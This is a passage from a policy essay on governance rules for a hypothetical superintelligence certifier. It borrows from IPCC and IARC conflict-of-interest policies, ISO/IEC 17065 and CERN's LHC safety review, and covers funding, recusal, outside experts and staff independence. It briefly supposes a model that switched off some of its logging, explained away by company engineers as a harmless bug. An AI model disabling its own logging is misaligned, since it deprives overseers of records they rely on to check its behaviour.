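Companies could pay part of the cost. ISO/IEC 17065 lets certifiers charge their clients, provided they keep identifying and addressing risks to their impartiality, including financial ones. That is reasonable for a laboratory that tests household appliances for hundreds of manufacturers, because it does not depend on any one of them. A certifier of superintelligence might have six potential clients, and each would know how much the certifier depended on it. A compulsory levy on all large developers, whether or not they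 applied for a certificate, would remove the incentive to please them, but only legislators could impose one.

Publishing the amounts is much easier. IARC lists what each country owes and has paid. Neither the Report nor the UN panel has published full figures like these.

Funding rules cannot bind a government that is prepared to leave. Lee, Amiri and Webber (2026) reported that on 7 January 2026 the United States announced its exit from the IPCC and 65 other international organisations and suspended its support for them. A certifier with a broad base of funders can survive such a departure, but its certificate would still be worth little if American companies could ignore it.

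### Declaring interests and acting on them

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors when the InterAcademy Council reviewed it in 2010. Critics were questioning the work of its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, as an adviser to, and board member of, energy companies. The reviewers didn't investigate the claims, which were outside their remit, but they recommended a rigorous policy for everyone responsible for the text. Governments adopted one in 2011. The Report has no procedure for declaring interests, so it is in roughly the same position as the IPCC in 2010.

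Under the policy the IPCC (2024) now applies, prospective lead authors must fill in a form before they can start. It covers their jobs, consulting, research grants, investments, patents and paid travel, and whether the outcome could affect close colleagues. They update it every year. If a candidate owns shares in a company that would profit from a particular finding, for example, the scientists leading her working group discuss the problem with her. She can sell the shares or recuse herself from the discussions they affect. If neither solves the problem, she can't take part unless a conflicts committee lets her continue because she can make a "unique contribution". The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for accepting it.

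This is a good procedure, and the Report could copy most of it quickly, but it has weaknesses that would matter more in certification. The forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the end of the assessment. People decide for themselves what is significant enough to declare. In 2013 the conflicts committee reviewed all 45 forms from the IPCC's leaders and found no conflict of interest, according to IPCC (2018). That finding may have been right, but some committee members were already worried about how little information the forms contained, and the chair agreed to ask 13 senior colleagues for more detail. Most of the committee's members also belong to the leadership whose forms they review, although nobody may judge their own case.

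A certifier should therefore publish the declarations of interests. This will deter some people, since few scientists want their savings made public. Publishing only the type of each tie and a rough range for its value would give readers most of what they need.

People declare their interests to IARC in confidence, but the agency publishes those it considers significant, sometimes under very detailed rules. IARC's *Preliminary List of Participants* for a review of lung cancer screening covers ties from the past four years. It leaves out those it treats as too small, including shares worth no more than $1,000 in total and consulting that accounts for no more than 2% of someone's working time or pay. The agency let a Polish surgeon take part as a full member because his advisory work for the drug company AstraZeneca had ended two years earlier, and it gave that reason in a footnote so readers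 could judge the decision.

But these rules would miss a large part of the problem in AI. The list of significant conflicts covers grants from private sources, which makes sense for cancer because the companies that make pesticides and drugs have the most obvious stake in the verdict. The list would probably leave out AISI's grant to LawZero and the money LawZero expects from Canada and Germany, although a government that hopes its country will win the AI race is an interested party too. The IPCC's form would catch more, because it covers support from any organisation with an interest in the subject.

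#### Opinions

The IPCC and IARC treat opinions differently when they check for conflicts of interest. Under the IPCC's policy, "holding a view that one believes to be correct" isn't a conflict if the person gains nothing from it. The IPCC calls a strongly held view a bias and tries to balance it with other views on the team. IARC's reviewers also consider public statements about a meeting's subject (Samet, Chiu and colleagues, *The IARC Monographs*, 2019), though most of the conflicts they look for are financial.

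A certifier could combine balance with recusal. A general opinion, such as "superintelligence is dangerous" or "the danger is exaggerated", would be acceptable on a panel that included people who disagreed. Someone who had already declared that a particular company couldn't be trusted, or had urged its staff to leave, would step aside from that company's application. A company could then try to provoke its critics into saying something disqualifying, so the panel would have to be large enough to do without them.

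Scientists also have opinions about their own research, but IARC lets them evaluate substances they have published on because its staff think decades of experience justify it. A colleague who didn't work on the study writes or checks its summary, and the whole group reviews the result. An AI certifier would need the same rule for safety methods, so that the inventor of a monitoring technique didn't decide how well it worked.

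#### Waiting periods and other jobs

The IPCC's policy covers only current interests, which include a job application but not the possibility of applying for a job. That may be too lenient for a certifier whose decision could be worth billions to a future employer. IARC bars working group members from paid consulting or expert testimony on the subject until it has published the final volume. ISO/IEC 17065 requires people who have advised a client on a product to wait before helping decide whether to certify it, but lets the certification body set the length of the wait.

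For superintelligence, it seems about right to bar the certifier's staff from working for any applicant in the two years before they join and the two years after they leave. The British research agency ARIA had to improvise restrictions when its chair took a job at Anthropic in 2026, and a rule written beforehand would have avoided some embarrassment. But a researcher who stays out of the industry for two years gives up a great deal of money and falls behind in a fast-moving field. The certifier would probably have to pay people during the wait.

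If the Report took on a certifying role, it would also have to pay its chair. The IPCC gives its chair no salary, and all three chairs up to 2010 had significant jobs elsewhere. Using a part-time chair whose home institution covers the costs is a sensible way to save money on a literature review, but in certification it would create the conflicts of interest that the other rules are meant to prevent.

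If governments paid the chair a salary, they could reasonably restrict the chair's other roles. The IPCC warns people who helped to write a text against approving it on behalf of a government. For the same reason, nobody should lead both the certifier and the body that reviews its certificates. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier can't design, make or sell the products it certifies, or advise its clients on them. An AI certifier would have to apply this rule to outside organisations that its members run, including non-profits like LawZero, if companies could come to need those organisations' systems to get a certificate. Some of the best-qualified people would then choose their laboratories over a role at the certifier.

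### When the builder writes the safety review

CERN's safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider is the best-known case of an organization judging whether its own project could destroy the world. Some critics feared that the collisions would produce microscopic black holes or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into strange matter. CERN's safety group, four of whose five physicists worked at CERN, responded in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008).

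The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already hit the Earth, the Sun and dense stars at energies above anything the collider could reach. Those bodies are still there, so such collisions can't be dangerous. The physicists added that any microscopic black hole should decay almost at once. If some were stable, cosmic rays would already have created them, and these black holes would have come to rest inside the Earth or other bodies without destroying them.

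A certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 could not have assessed its own machine as CERN did. The standard even requires someone other than the product's evaluators to make the final decision. CERN's review was still fairly convincing because it relied on published physics and on stars that anyone can observe, so a physicist who distrusted CERN could check the argument. A committee of outside scientists also reviewed it. The authors' employer matters less when readers can check everything. Cosmic rays have produced comparable collisions for billions of years, but there is no such natural record for training superintelligence. A developer's safety case would rest on its own tests of its own system, so it would matter a great deal who assessed it.

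Even an honest and expert review can contain a mistake. An earlier safety argument for RHIC, an American collider, turned out to have a significant flaw that the experts had missed, according to *Probing the Improbable* (2008). The paper's central point is a short piece of arithmetic. If *A* means that the safety argument is sound, the chance of a disaster *X* is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

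The first part is the risk if the argument is right, and reviewers usually report only this. The second is the risk if the argument is wrong. Suppose a review puts the chance of disaster at practically zero, but one in 1,000 such reviews contains a serious error, and a disaster would follow in one in 1,000 of those cases. The true risk is then about one in a million, however low the review's own estimate is. One of CERN's reviewers, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance that the collider assessment contained an error at something like one in 10 or one in 100. An error would have made Mangano's figure meaningless, though it wouldn't have made the collider dangerous.

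With superintelligence, the risk from a flawed safety case could be much larger. If a flawed case led to disaster one time in ten, reviewers would have to be right 9,999 times out of 10,000 to bring that risk down to one in 100,000. Nobody could honestly claim that record for a new kind of technology.

This is a reason to add a rule that none of the impartiality policies contain. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends that one team make the case for safety and another look for flaws in it. A certifier could pay a second team to look for flaws in every application, and publish both teams' arguments. That would take up the time of scarce experts, and a team whose job is to find problems will always find some, so the judges would have to decide which ones mattered.

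### Experts who can speak but not decide

The obvious objection to these rules is that they exclude the people who know the most. The engineers who train frontier models work for the companies that would apply for certification, and many academics in the field have grants from those companies or hope to work for them. Without any of these people, a certifier might be impartial but know very little about the system it is assessing.

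IARC faced the same dilemma, because companies pay for many studies of chemicals and cancer. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004) describes the agency's solution, a separate category for invited specialists, who have essential knowledge but also a real or apparent conflict of interest. They can join the discussion at meetings, comment on drafts and write about how people are exposed to a substance. They can't chair a group, write about the cancer evidence or take part in the verdict, on which only full members vote. The agency publishes the specialists' conflicts.

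The list for the lung cancer meetings of 2025 and 2026 has one invited specialist, Peter Mazzone of the Cleveland Clinic, whose unit receives research money from several diagnostics companies. Company employees usually get a smaller role. IARC's *List of Participants* (2025) for an autumn 2025 meeting on atrazine and two other agricultural chemicals shows 23 members, one of whom couldn't attend, and no invited specialists. Employees of Syngenta, BASF and Bayer came as observers. Observers can speak if the chair lets them, and they agree not to lobby the members. The agency asks everyone to report attempts to influence them and says it will reveal any that happen.

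An AI certifier could do much the same. When a company applied for a certificate, its engineers could explain how the model works and, for example, why it switched off some of its logging. They would answer the panel's questions and then leave while it deliberated. That would be a little stricter than IARC's arrangement, which lets invited specialists stay for the discussion. People from rival companies, whose interests would be just as strong but opposed, could also attend and point out anything that seemed implausible.

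This answers a good part of the objection, but IARC can rely on the arrangement mainly because its evidence is public. Its working groups consider an unpublished study from a regulator or company only if the regulator or company publishes enough of it for others to judge its quality. If an invited specialist says that a study was badly designed, a member can read the study. But an engineer from an AI company could determine the result without a vote by saying that a model's strange behaviour came from a harmless software bug, because the panel may have no way to check. The company owns the model and the logs, and employs the only staff who understand them.

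Requiring companies to hand over the model and the records, with penalties for misleading the panel, would reduce this dependence. The certifier would also need some technical staff of its own, and AISI has shown that a government can recruit them. People who have recently left a company could help once they had sold their shares and completed their waiting period, though their knowledge would be getting outdated in the meantime.

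The supply of experts is also smaller. IARC found 23 people without disqualifying conflicts to evaluate three agricultural chemicals. Finding that many for frontier AI would be hard, and the rules about government money would make it harder. The certifier might have to accept some experts with conflicts under the IPCC's exception for people who make a unique contribution, and publish its reasons. But if it did this for half its panel, the conflict rule would mean little, and it might be better to admit that nobody could yet certify the system.

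### Staff who answer to the certifier

Staff would handle everything a certifier's judges read, just as a mostly British secretariat handles the advisory panel's comments on the Report. Staff loyal to a host ministry could delay an awkward document or leave a paragraph out of a summary, and the judges might never find out.

The IPCC's experience suggests that even well-meant support brings influence. Two scientists led each of its working groups, and one of them had a support unit funded by his or her own country. The InterAcademy Council's reviewers found that this scientist generally had "a particularly strong voice" in the group. Only rich countries had been willing to pay for these units, so in practice that scientist had to come from one. The central secretariat had a different problem, because its staff answered to the chair on technical matters but to two UN bodies on personnel matters,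 and a person's career usually depends on whoever handles personnel.

The reviewers proposed an executive director elected by member governments and senior enough to stand up to the lead scientists. A certifier should let its panel hire the director instead, because governments that elected one could bargain over the post. The panel should also be able to dismiss the director, who would hire all other staff with money from the common fund. Officials on loan from a government could help with translation or travel but shouldn't handle evidence on a company from their own country.

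IARC is less strict than this. Its staff take part in the discussions and write text when the chairs ask them to, but they can't vote. This works partly because they work for the agency, which is in Lyon, and not for the French government. A British-hosted certifier could likewise have offices in London without being staffed by civil servants. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UN member states also wanted the UN to provide administrative support for their panel but stay out of its working procedures and content.

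Independence would cost money and mean losing some expertise. AISI's staff know the models well and can handle classified material, and a new organisation would take years to match them. It would also need to be a legal entity to employ people and sue over broken contracts. A national charity could be set up quickly but would be subject to the law of one country. An agency like IARC can get more protection, but governments have to agree on it first.

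### What could change now

The 2024 rules call for a review, which the chair, the panel and the government could use to adopt a register of interests, a recusal rule and a fixed term without parliamentary approval. These changes would make the Report easier to trust as a literature review and would test some of the rules for a certifying role while little was at stake, but they would not make the Report a certifier.

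Rules that bind companies or governments, such as a levy, a duty to hand over records or a guarantee that a finding won't affect funding, would need a treaty or new law. In the middle column of the table, "now" marks a change the Report could make within its present set-up, and "law" marks one that would need a treaty or legislation.

| The Report's present rule | What a certifying role would need | Precedent |
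|---|---|---|
| A minister appoints the chair; governments nominate the advisory panel | Now: an open call for writers and advisers, with names published two months ahead. Law: an independent committee that chooses the judges | IARC's advance list of names; the IPCC Bureau's final selection |
| No published term for the chair, and extensions at a minister's discretion | Now: one fixed term, with no reappointment | The single term that the InterAcademy Council recommended |
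| Nothing on dismissal | Law: listed grounds, and a decision by people who don't fund the certifier | Consent of MPs to dismiss the head of Britain's budget forecaster |
| The British government pays | Law: five-year commitments from at least ten payers, a reserve, and a levy on all large developers | IARC's shared dues, though these don't include a levy |
| Contracts are public, the full cost isn't | Now: yearly accounts showing each payer and amount | IARC's published table of dues |
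| Contributors' interests should be transparent, but there is no register | Now: public declarations covering four years, including government grants | IARC's footnotes; the questions on the IPCC's form |
| Nothing on recusal | Now: mandatory recusal, with published reasons for any exception | The IPCC's conflict policy |
| No waiting periods or limits on other roles | Law: a salaried chair, two years' separation from applicants before and after, and no stake in products that need certificates | IARC's ban on related paid work until publication; ISO/IEC 17065 |
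| Companies comment on drafts in private | Now: publish their comments and the replies. Law: a duty to answer questions and hand over records, with no part in the verdict | Cogliano and colleagues on invited specialists, who have no such legal duty |
| The chair decides, and panel members can add dissent notes | Law: separate people to test and to decide, and a second team to argue against approval | ISO/IEC 17065; the two-team proposal for RHIC |
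| Staff from AISI and Mila | Law: a director and staff whom the certifier employs itself | Cogliano and colleagues on IARC's non-voting staff; the InterAcademy Council's proposed director |
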